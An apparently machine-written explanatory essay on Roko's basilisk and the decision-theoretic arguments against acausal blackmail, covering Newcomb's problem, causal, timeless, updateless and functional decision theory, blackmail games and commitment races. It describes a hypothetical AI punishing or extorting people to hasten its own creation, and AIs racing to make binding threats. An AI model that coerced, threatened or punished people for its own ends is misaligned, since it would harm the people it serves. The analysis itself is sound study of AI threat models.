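# Decision-theoretic rebuttals to Roko's basilisk and acausal blackmail

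## What does Roko's argument claim, and what does it assume?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for having failed to help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The name comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Here, a basilisk is any information that harms the people who learn it. The AI in Roko's argument would single out people who had foreseen it and done too little to help create it.

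The argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The threat it describes is odd because the AI does not exist yet, cannot send anyone a message, and could punish people only after they had made their choices. Whether such a threat makes sense depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts, and the theories imply different choices in some older puzzles about prediction.

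### The post of July 2010

Roko wrote for LessWrong readers who knew the site's vocabulary. A "singularity" was an explosion of machine intelligence, and a "singleton" was the superintelligent system it produced. His target was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI pursue what humanity would want if it knew and understood more. Yudkowsky had already called CEV obsolete, but people on LessWrong still discussed it in 2010 as a plan for a safe AI, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, which is hostile to the site.

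The wiki that LessWrong shares with its sister site, the Alignment Forum, preserves the central passage. If the singularity went well, Roko wrote, the singleton might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and had given less than their whole disposable income to reducing them. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may later prefer not to carry out. Roko did not number his premises, but the argument needs five:

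1. A very powerful AI will one day exist.
2. It will want its creation to have come sooner.
3. It will be able to punish people who knew of it and did not help.
4. It will reason acausally, which means that it will give weight to how its choices match other agents' predictions of them, as well as to what its choices cause.
5. People who live before the AI can predict it well enough for the threat to move them.

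If all five assumptions hold, the AI has a reason to be the sort of agent that punishes, and people who see this have a reason to give more.

The second premise is stronger for a humane AI than for an indifferent one. RationalWiki notes that more than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent those deaths would count each day of delay as a great loss. Roko concluded that an AI built on CEV might punish people because of its good intentions. He granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

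The third premise also assumes that the AI could punish people by punishing simulations of them, since many would be dead by the time it existed. RationalWiki objects that the data for an accurate simulation would no longer exist, and that the threat fails against anyone who does not regard a simulated copy as himself. These objections do not apply to people who expect to be alive when the AI arrives.

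Roko inferred from the fifth premise that the AI would have more reason to threaten people who had thought about his argument, because they could better simulate its reasoning. LessWrong readers therefore treated the post itself as a possible hazard. The inference also implied, perversely, that the less generous half of those already working on the problem might live in torment, while those who ignored it would enjoy a world of plenty.

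Roko argued that nobody should build an AI of this design because it would torture people, though popular retellings often present his argument as an appeal for money. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes an exchange from the original comments in which a reader objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the institute that hoped to build the AI. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce existential risk. Bensinger explains the confusion by noting that someone who asserts that P implies Q may be arguing for Q, or may be arguing against P because Q is unacceptable. Roko was doing the latter.

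Roko did offer existing donors a way out, which gave the post its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. A donor who firmly resolved to give away any winnings would therefore have donated the full amount in at least one branch. None of the five premises depends on this scheme.

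### Newcomb's problem and the copy

The fourth premise is the most important theoretically, and two puzzles explain it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) specify that her past predictions were 99% accurate. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

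According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent takes both boxes because her choice cannot change their contents and, whatever box B holds, she is $1,000 richer if she also takes box A. But the predictor foresaw this reasoning, so at 99% predictive accuracy, people who take both boxes average $11,000 and people who take only box B average $990,000. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) reports the causal theorists' reply that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people, much as she might reward people for believing that the sky is green. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only box B.

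A Newcomblike problem is any decision problem in which someone else's act depends on a prediction of one's choice. The prisoner's dilemma becomes one when the players are alike enough. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating, and the Alignment Forum wiki gives these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $10 each | $0 for the first, $15 for the second |
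| **First player defects** | $15 for the first, $0 for the second | $1 each |

Suppose the first player thinks the second will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars to her, and defecting is worth 15*p* + (1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1, so defecting earns her 4*p* + 1 dollars more in expectation, whatever *p* is. Two CDT agents will therefore defect and get $1 each, although both would have preferred the $10 from mutual cooperation.

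Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first. The two will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. A CDT agent still defects, because she holds the copy's move fixed at some unknown *p* while she varies her own. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that this reasoning gives weight to impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. They add that the likeness need not be perfect. With the payoffs above, if the other player matches one's move with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 10*q* and defecting is worth 15 − 14*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 62.5%. A causal theorist will reject this calculation because it treats one's own move as evidence about the other player's.

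Yudkowsky and Soares connect the two puzzles by noting that Newcomb's predictor has an accurate mental model of the agent, which serves the same role as the copy. They compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other.

Yudkowsky built timeless decision theory (TDT) on this observation. His one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 summary, is that an agent should choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. In other words, she should choose as if deciding what her decision procedure will output wherever anything runs or predicts it. A TDT agent cooperates with her copy because her procedure's output determines both moves, and she takes only box B for the same reason.

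The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT treats copies and predictions much as TDT does, but it also has the agent choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each possible situation. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before she had observed anything.

Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent who takes that as settled and then chooses her best act keeps the $100, because she can no longer win the prize. LessWrong's wiki entry on UDT points out that a CDT agent would refuse to pay at this point, even though she would have promised to pay if asked early enough. A UDT agent pays, because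 before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). The habit of honouring a policy even when doing so leaves the agent worse off matters for Roko's argument, because carrying out a threat also leaves the agent worse off.

Agents who reason like this can coordinate by predicting each other, even if they cannot affect each other causally. When this coordination benefits both sides, it is called acausal trade. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld extends the idea to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, arguing that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for us. Acausal blackmail replaces the offer with a threat, which works only because the target predicts the threatener.

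### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum wiki reduces Roko's argument to a model with two agents. Alice lives before Bob but has an exact copy of his source code. Bob's program produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice is certain that Bob will exist.

Some made-up numbers show how the threat is supposed to work. Suppose the money is worth 10 to each of them, being punished is worth -100 to Alice, and punishing her is worth -1 to Bob. If Alice reads in the code that Bob punishes people who leave him nothing, she compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100 and leaves the money. Bob gains 10 and never has to punish anybody. If she reads that Bob never punishes, she keeps the money and he gains nothing. The policy of punishing is therefore worth 10 to Bob, even though he does not yet exist when it influences Alice.

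If Bob follows CDT, he cannot make this threat. By the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or kept it. Punishing her would leave him 1 worse off and change nothing, so he will not do it, and Alice can see this in his code. Committing himself on the first day of his existence to punish her would not help either, because that commitment would also come after Alice's choice and could not cause it. Most of Roko's first critics made this everyday objection that punishment after the fact gains nothing.

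Bob may reason differently if he follows TDT or UDT. When Alice works through his code, she in effect runs a copy of him in her head. If his procedure outputs "punish", so does the copy, and Alice reacts to that. Bob is then in the position of the player who faces a copy, so he seems to have a reason to punish that a CDT agent lacks. The same reasoning that lets two agents cooperate for $10 each seems to let one of them extort money from the other.

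The wiki rightly says only that Bob can "seemingly" blackmail Alice. The numbers above favour Bob because they are based on the assumption that Alice gives in after reading his code. If she ignored the threat, as Yudkowsky advised from the start, Bob would gain nothing by making it. The model also assumes that Alice has Bob's exact code, but nobody in 2010 had the code of any future AI.

### Who accepts the argument

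Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and its comments within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right but had feared that a repaired version of the argument might work. The ban drew far more attention to the argument than the post had.

The ban also made it hard for outsiders to know what LessWrong's users believed. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* reported that at least some of them accepted the premises. According to the Alignment Forum wiki, however, the outlets that made such claims offered no evidence beyond the ban itself, and users broadly rejected the argument at the time and have grown more sceptical since. Bensinger likewise writes that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's basic points. The wiki also quotes Gwern, a long-standing user, as saying that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously".

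These witnesses all come from the community whose reputation was at stake, and the deletion makes it hard to check their accounts against the original thread. RationalWiki, by contrast, reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in danger, and that some people suffered real distress even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. Roko himself took it seriously. Some months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind it, and put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500.

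In the only survey on the subject, a 2016 poll of readers of LessWrong and related blogs, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 1,055 (71.8%) said no, 339 (23.1%) said yes but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 (5.1%) said yes without qualification. Eight people who called the argument correct had also said that they did not know what it was. On a separate question, 94.5% of respondents said they were not currently worried about the basilisk.

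The respondents were volunteers, and a few per cent of people will agree to almost anything in a poll, so the 5.1% probably overestimates sincere belief. The 23.1% is harder to interpret because it could include people who thought the reasoning was valid but one of the premises was false. No comparable survey of professional decision theorists seems to exist.

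## Would an AI gain anything by punishing people once it exists?

The simplest reply to Roko, as with Bob under CDT, is that the punishment would use up resources and come too late to change anyone's choice. In a 2014 Reddit statement, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

A benevolent AI would also have moral reasons not to punish people. Roko thought that a utilitarian AI might override them in order to be created sooner. But once the AI exists, torturing people saves nobody, so a utilitarian AI that followed CDT would count the torture as a pure loss. Because most people abhor torture and blackmail, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI built to pursue humanity's considered wishes would not use them. His argument does not apply to an AI with other goals.

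In the same statement, Yudkowsky conceded that the objection that punishment comes too late depends on CDT. If people predict what the AI will do when deciding whether to help it, as Alice did with Bob, a policy of punishing might have gained it something, although no single punishment does. Yudkowsky accepted that most arguments against mutual defection, including his own TDT, also count against this first objection to Roko. Someone who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem cannot dismiss the basilisk just by pointing out that the future does not cause the past.

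An agent who cooperates with her copy need not also give in to threats. Two copies that cooperate do better than if both had defected, so each wants the other to predict it correctly. The target of a threat does worse than if the threatener had never considered her, so she wants the threat to fail. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2010, in his angry comment on Roko's post. He advised people to accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought this was obviously the right equilibrium, but admitted that nobody had worked out TDT well enough to prove it. He also told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in detail, and suggested that a well-designed AI could later cancel out the effects of any real blackmail, so that nobody would gain from it.

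### How many people would have to give in

A LessWrong user called Manfred presented the dispute as a table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the human's.

| | AI punishes her | AI spares her |
|---|---|---|
| **Human gives in** | +10, −1 | +11, −1 |
| **Human refuses** | −1, −10 | 0, 0 |

Giving in costs the human 1 and is worth 11 to the AI, and punishing her costs the AI 1. (The human's −1 in the top left cell looks too mild, since she would pay and suffer as well. A figure near −11 would make more sense, but the AI's payoffs do not depend on it.)

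Whatever the human has done, the AI does better by sparing her. It gets 11 instead of 10 if she gave in, and 0 instead of −1 if she refused. In game theory terms, sparing her dominates punishing her, which expresses the objection from lateness in numbers. Punishing everybody regardless of behaviour would be worse than useless, because someone who expects to suffer either way may as well not help. To have any influence, the AI would have to punish only the people who refuse.

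Manfred's payoffs also yield a threshold for that policy, though the calculation that follows is not his. Let *q* be the share of threatened people who give in because of the threat. The AI gains 11 from each of them and spends 1 on punishing each of the others, so its average payoff per person is

11*q* − (1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 1.

An AI that never punished anyone would get 0 from the same people, since none of them would have helped without the threat. The threat therefore benefits the AI only if *q* exceeds 1/12, or about 8.3%. The AI loses 0.4 per person threatened if 5% of people give in, and gains 1.4 if 20% do.

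Only people who help because of the threat itself count towards *q*. Someone who would have worked on AI anyway, for the salary or out of altruism, doesn't count. Someone who gives in to a frightening story also doesn't count if she would have believed it regardless of what the AI was really going to do, because the AI could bluff and still have her help without punishing anyone.

The figure of 1/12 depends on invented payoffs. More generally, if a person's help adds *G* to the AI's payoff and punishing a person subtracts *c*, the threshold is *c*/(*G* + *c*). A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish a simulated person. If *c* were 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold would fall below one person in a thousand. A benevolent AI that counted the human's payoffs equally with its own would gain 10 from each person who gave in and lose 11 for each person it punished, which would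 raise the threshold to about 52%. Roko could answer that a humane AI would also count the lives saved by an earlier start, which would raise *G* and lower the threshold.

The threshold alone does not refute the basilisk, because one can choose payoffs that make the threshold tiny. But if nobody gives in, the AI loses *c* on every person it threatens, however small *c* is. The people it targets can therefore make the policy a net loss by refusing.

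There is little evidence about the real value of *q*. In the 2016 poll, 5.1% of respondents called Roko's argument correct, but nobody asked them whether they had acted on that belief. The LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* grants that most users think acausal extortion does not work on people, but finds their reasons inconclusive and suggests that the basilisk may already have "ensnared" some. Roko reported that one person at the institute that hoped to build the AI had terrible nightmares about it, but these would benefit the AI only if that person also helped.

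### Refusing without a separate precommitment

People who want to avoid threats want potential blackmailers to predict that they will refuse. They can achieve this by precommitting to refuse, for example by signing a contract that makes paying worse for them than the threatened harm. Agents who follow UDT or functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's successor to TDT, don't need to precommit. FDT tells an agent to ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results.

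Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and once the program is running, the blackmailer cannot stop it herself. She predicts her target perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The target now learns by letter that the program is running and must decide whether to pay.

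Once a CDT agent has the letter, she pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows it is safe to run the program. The CDT agent would have done better as someone who refuses, and she would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing.

An FDT agent compares two outputs of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay" on receiving such a letter, the blackmailer will have predicted this and run the program, and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will have predicted that, and she will not have received a letter. So she refuses, even with the letter in front of her. She gets the benefit of a precommitment because she makes the choice she would have bound herself to make.

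The FDT agent does not always refuse, however. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay with probability 0.09%, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so she refuses. The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but this is evidently a slip for 0.11%.) The worse the threatened harm is relative to the demand, the lower the error rate must be for refusing to be the better policy. If the harm is a million times worse than the demand, a refuser's chance of suffering it must be less than one in a million. This matters for Roko's argument because the threatened harm is torture and the demand is a donation.

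The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail has an easier task than Roko's AI would, because her program carries out the threat and she never has to decide whether to hurt herself for no gain. The AI would have no such program running before it existed, so it would have to choose the punishment itself.

Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent needs two ideas to resist blackmail in general. The first is to choose policies instead of single acts. A designer would want an agent to refuse blackmail, and an agent that chooses policies applies the same reasoning even after it has been threatened. The second is to judge policies by more than their causal effects, because an agent that considers only those effects remains vulnerable in a case they call Retro Blackmail.

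In Retro Blackmail, a researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it can never pay. The system knows all this, and the researcher knows that it can modify itself.

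A CDT agent declines the chance to commit itself to not paying, even though CDT agents value precommitment. It would commit if it knew that someone was about to copy its current code, because the copy would contain the commitment. But here the researcher bases his prediction on older code, and the agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect how a copy of that code behaves. It concludes that committing would not change whether he releases the virus. If he does release it, the agent would rather be free to pay $100 million than bound to lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein reckon that it might even pay $49 million to prevent someone from imposing the commitment on it.

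The second idea corrects this mistake. A UDT agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that the researcher is also running. If the agent decides to modify itself, the copy he examines makes the same decision, and he sees that a threat would fail. So the agent modifies itself, and the researcher never releases the virus.

The same reasoning that exposes a CDT agent to Retro Blackmail would stop a CDT superintelligence from threatening the people of 2010, just as it stopped Bob from threatening Alice. The superintelligence might still bind itself to punish people who had not yet made their choices, but that would be ordinary deterrence. A UDT superintelligence, however, would carry out a punishment if the policy had looked worthwhile in advance, so people's protection against it depends on how few of them would give in.

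UDT and FDT are unfinished, however. To decide whether to refuse, an FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no fully satisfactory account of such suppositions exists, and Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, counts formalising precommitment as part of an important open question. The verdict in Mechanical Blackmail seems clear because the case specifies exactly how the prediction depends on the agent, but nobody can specify such a dependence between a person in 2010 and an AI that does not exist.

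### Whether refusing is rational after the threat arrives

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to refuse once the blackmail letter has arrived. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls the advice to refuse "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone with a secret that would ruin her, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who has already received one, since for her "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

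Schwarz accepts that a disposition to refuse blackmail can be useful. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole lifetime might build it in, since known refusers attract fewer blackmailers. But he denies that every act produced by a useful disposition is rational. He also admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. The disagreement covers fewer cases than his example suggests, because an FDT agent would also pay the $1 unless the blackmailer very rarely threatened refusers by mistake. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

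Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), long before FDT. He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has turned himself into a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even at great cost to himself. He makes the other man work for him by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The victim then turns himself into a threat-ignorer, and the threats stop because they would be pointless. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The victim ignores him, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to ignore this threat.

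Defenders of FDT reply that the victim knows less about her situation than Schwarz assumes. To predict her, a blackmailer has to work out what she would do if the letter came, and that imagined victim reasons exactly as she does. The LessWrong user dxu argued that the person considering the letter could therefore be either the real victim or a hypothetical one, and that her decision determines which she is. Schwarz answered in the comments on his post that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. A victim could reasonably doubt which she was if the blackmailer simulated people in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, but she would have no such reason for doubt if the blackmailer relied on character references.

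In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better overall. The post describes a demon who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, but those who would have taken one box in the original leave with $1,000, while the others leave with $1,001,000. Which disposition earns more depends on which demon one is more likely to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such games as unfair because they penalise people for what they would do in a different problem. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied more practically that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, and hardly anyone behaves like the second demon. Similarly, a reputation for refusing blackmail is valuable if most blackmailers want to be paid, but dangerous if many would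 rather make an example of people who refuse.

An agent doesn't need FDT to deter blackmail either. Schwarz points out that a proud CDT agent, who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit, has an ordinary reason to refuse. Blackmailers will avoid her too. On his account of precommitment, an agent who has bound herself to refuse also refuses, but she makes no decision at that point because she is only carrying out an earlier plan.

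A causal theorist can agree with all of this and still reject the basilisk. Schwarz and Parfit discuss victims who already face a threat and whose payment would remove it. One can hold that a victim should pay a blackmailer whose program is already running, but no such program is running in Roko's case, and nobody has received a threat from his AI. A person who worries about the basilisk has only inferred that some future AI would have a reason to punish her, and that inference fails if the AI follows CDT.

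This defence fails if the person becomes convinced that the AI would punish people who refuse. The punishment would come after her choice, so CDT would then tell her to give in. She might become convinced if she expected the AI's builders to use UDT, or expected the AI to want revenge for its own sake, since the pride that makes it rational to resist a threat under CDT can also make it rational to carry one out. People who would give in if they were convinced could also make a policy of threats worthwhile for a UDT superintelligence.

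## Could the AI commit to punishing even those who refuse?

A refusal policy protects people only if the AI takes it into account when deciding whether to threaten them. In a reply to Bensinger, the LessWrong user V_V pointed out that the AI might not. If Alice can precommit to ignore Bob's threats, Bob can precommit to ignore her precommitment. She then expects him to punish her even if she has resolved to refuse, so she gains nothing from that resolution. Each could then respond to the other with further commitments.

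V_V wrote that whoever commits first generally wins such a contest, which ought to favour Alice because she lives before Bob. But living first does not help her if both reason acausally. Even before Bob exists, Alice can predict that he will have an incentive to threaten her and disregard her precommitment, which gives her a reason not to make it.

Bensinger granted that some decision theories probably let agents blackmail each other acausally, but he answered that humans don't follow any decision theory consistently. People give in to some blackmailers and resist others, and he expected the same mixture if many people came to take acausal blackmail seriously. Roko needed to show either that rationality requires people to give in or that some known human irrationality makes them certain to, and Bensinger thought Roko had shown neither. He also said that a blackmailer would most like to frighten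 people into obeying and then not bother to punish anyone, so its threats would be hard to believe.

This puts the burden of proof on Roko, but it doesn't settle V_V's contest. It may even help the basilisk, because a threat that takes few enough resources can benefit the AI even when very few people give in, and Bensinger expected that some would.

### The Baron and the Countess

A few months before Roko's post, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), which describes a model of when a blackmailer wins. Yudkowsky had presented the model at a workshop. In it, Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. If the affair becomes public, each loses 100. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10.

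The Baron chooses among four tactics, each a plan for what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. The first number in each pair is his payoff and the second is hers.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | He reveals: −90, −110 | He keeps quiet: 0, 0 | Don't pay |
| Blabbermouth | He reveals: −90, −110 | He reveals: −100, −100 | Don't pay |
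| Not-a-word | He keeps quiet: 10, −10 | He keeps quiet: 0, 0 | Don't pay |
| Blackmail | He keeps quiet: 10, −10 | He reveals: −100, −100 | Pay |

The Baron assumes that the Countess will know his tactic and make her best reply to it. Blackmail gets him 10 and no other tactic gets him more than 0, so he commits to blackmail. She pays, and he never has to reveal anything. Armstrong notes that the Baron could therefore also threaten to burn down his own palace, and he would lose nothing by making the threat as long as he could still commit to carrying it out.

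Such commitments are hard to make believable. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture on threats in diplomacy, Ellsberg observes that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. Armstrong removes this difficulty by letting the two players read each other's source code.

The Baron's advantage comes from how Armstrong wrote the two programs. The Baron's program checks how the Countess would respond to each tactic. Hers identifies the tactic he has chosen, treats it as fixed and picks the better of her two options, without considering how he would react to her. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", which two agents cannot both hold over each other. Armstrong points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem also holds it.

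Under these payoffs, the Baron could be the one who adapts instead of the Countess. If her program refused to pay no matter what tactic he chose, he would get 0 for keeping quiet and −100 for revealing the affair, so he would leave her alone. An early draft of the post said that she could not escape his threats. A commenter who knew the workshop's conclusions corrected this, saying that a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed, but that she could also simply decide not to pay. If each ignores the other's commitment, the affair comes out and both lose 100.

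A future AI would meet some of Armstrong's conditions. It would act after people had chosen, and it could make its punishments depend on their choices. But it could not make people treat its tactic as fixed, as the Countess does when she reads the Baron's code. Someone who doesn't know what the AI has committed to cannot adapt to it, while the AI could learn from the historical record that she refused. Her ignorance therefore puts her closer to the Baron's position than to the Countess's. She gives up this advantage if she reasons like V_V's Alice and concludes that the AI must have committed itself to ignore her refusal, so she had better obey.

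### Commitment races

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the risks of advanced AI, called this kind of contest a commitment race. Each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. He wrote that agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

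His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

For Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An AI that will exist in a century can therefore race someone alive now to commit, if each can work out something about the other by thinking. This also gives both of them a reason to commit before they have thought very much. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them, but use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable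 demand as bullying, and they go to war.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about AI agents that people deploy. Binding commitments could help agents that have little reason to trust one another, but could also make threats of extortion credible. Incompatible commitments could lead to conflict.

Martín Soto, who has studied updateless reasoning with the decision theorist Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that UDT does not remove the problem of the race, even though a UDT agent doesn't need to precommit. A UDT agent's policy is best only according to its prior, the beliefs it started with, and two agents with different priors can adopt policies that clash.

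Armstrong's payoffs can illustrate this, though neither he nor Soto does this calculation. Suppose some Barons can tell which Countesses would pay and threaten only those. Stubborn Barons cannot tell, so they threaten everyone, and they always carry out their threats if refused. Both kinds threaten a Countess who would pay, so she loses 10. Only stubborn Barons threaten a Countess who would refuse, so her expected loss is 100 times the probability of meeting one. Refusing is better if she thinks fewer than 10% of Barons are stubborn. A Baron who cannot tell Countesses apart has to threaten all of them or none. Being stubborn is better for him than threatening nobody if he thinks more than 10/11 of Countesses (about 91%) would pay.

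If the Countess thinks 5% of Barons are stubborn and the Baron thinks 95% of Countesses pay, she commits to refusing and he commits to being stubborn. Each has chosen the best policy given their own prior, and each loses 100.

They could avoid this by learning more about each other first. But Soto argues that if an agent lets its choice depend on what the other side does, it will avoid the crash, but the other side can exploit that dependence by committing to something harsh. Merely thinking hard about the other side can leave the agent open to the same exploitation. So the agent has to decide in advance which information to let its choice depend on, using only its prior.

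Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information because, whatever it learns, it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self may have wanted the wrong response. He thinks nobody has given a convincing reason to expect that most superintelligences will begin with beliefs that let them coordinate, though he does not predict that they will fight.

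A UDT superintelligence could make this mistake about humans. If its prior implied that most people give in to threats, it might commit to punishing refusers without first consulting any record of how people had behaved. If nearly everyone had refused, the policy would turn out badly for the AI, but the AI would still carry out the punishments.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. His counterexample is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. Always accepting would invite such demands, but always refusing would lose the responder $4 each time. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer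 then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5.

For any demand *d* above $5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*:

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under 83.3% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 62.5% | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
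| $9 | just under 55.6% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The responder uses the same probabilities whether or not the proposer has committed, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early. The rule also limits the damage when two honest players disagree about what is fair, since they still reach a deal most of the time.

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, answered that he did not know how to turn this reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural issue he could not resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution ought to have.

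The rule makes unfair demands unprofitable, but DiGiovanni (2023) also objects, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that this deters only an opponent who takes the rule into account when choosing his demand. The responder keeps her policy independent of his to avoid being exploited, and he may do the same. DiGiovanni adds that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a bargaining problem differently, so sharing a theory does not guarantee compatible demands. He still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because they are riskier than fair ones.

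Mikhail Samin, another LessWrong writer, extended Yudkowsky's rule to threats. In his version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the swerver gets −1, and each gets −100 if they crash. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would average 2, which Samin treats as the fair result. He would swerve 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight, so that driver would average 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 he could have had by cooperating. Samin would crash 3% of the time against such a driver, whereas someone who never gave in would crash every time.

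The rule works similarly for the Countess. If she pays 90% of the time, a Baron who always carries out his threat when she refuses averages −1, so he would do better to leave her alone. She averages −19 against him, compared with −100 if she never paid.

Samin's rule helps a target a lot when the threatener would also suffer badly, as in Chicken, but it does much less for the targets of Roko's AI. With Manfred's payoffs, a target can safely give in only about 8% of the time. If the AI has committed to punishing refusers anyway, she averages about −9.3, barely better than the −10 she would get by always refusing. The less the AI would lose by punishing her, the less often she can give in, so when it would lose very little, the rule is almost the same as always refusing. Samin also advises people who know nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in, and nobody knows the payoffs of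 Roko's AI.

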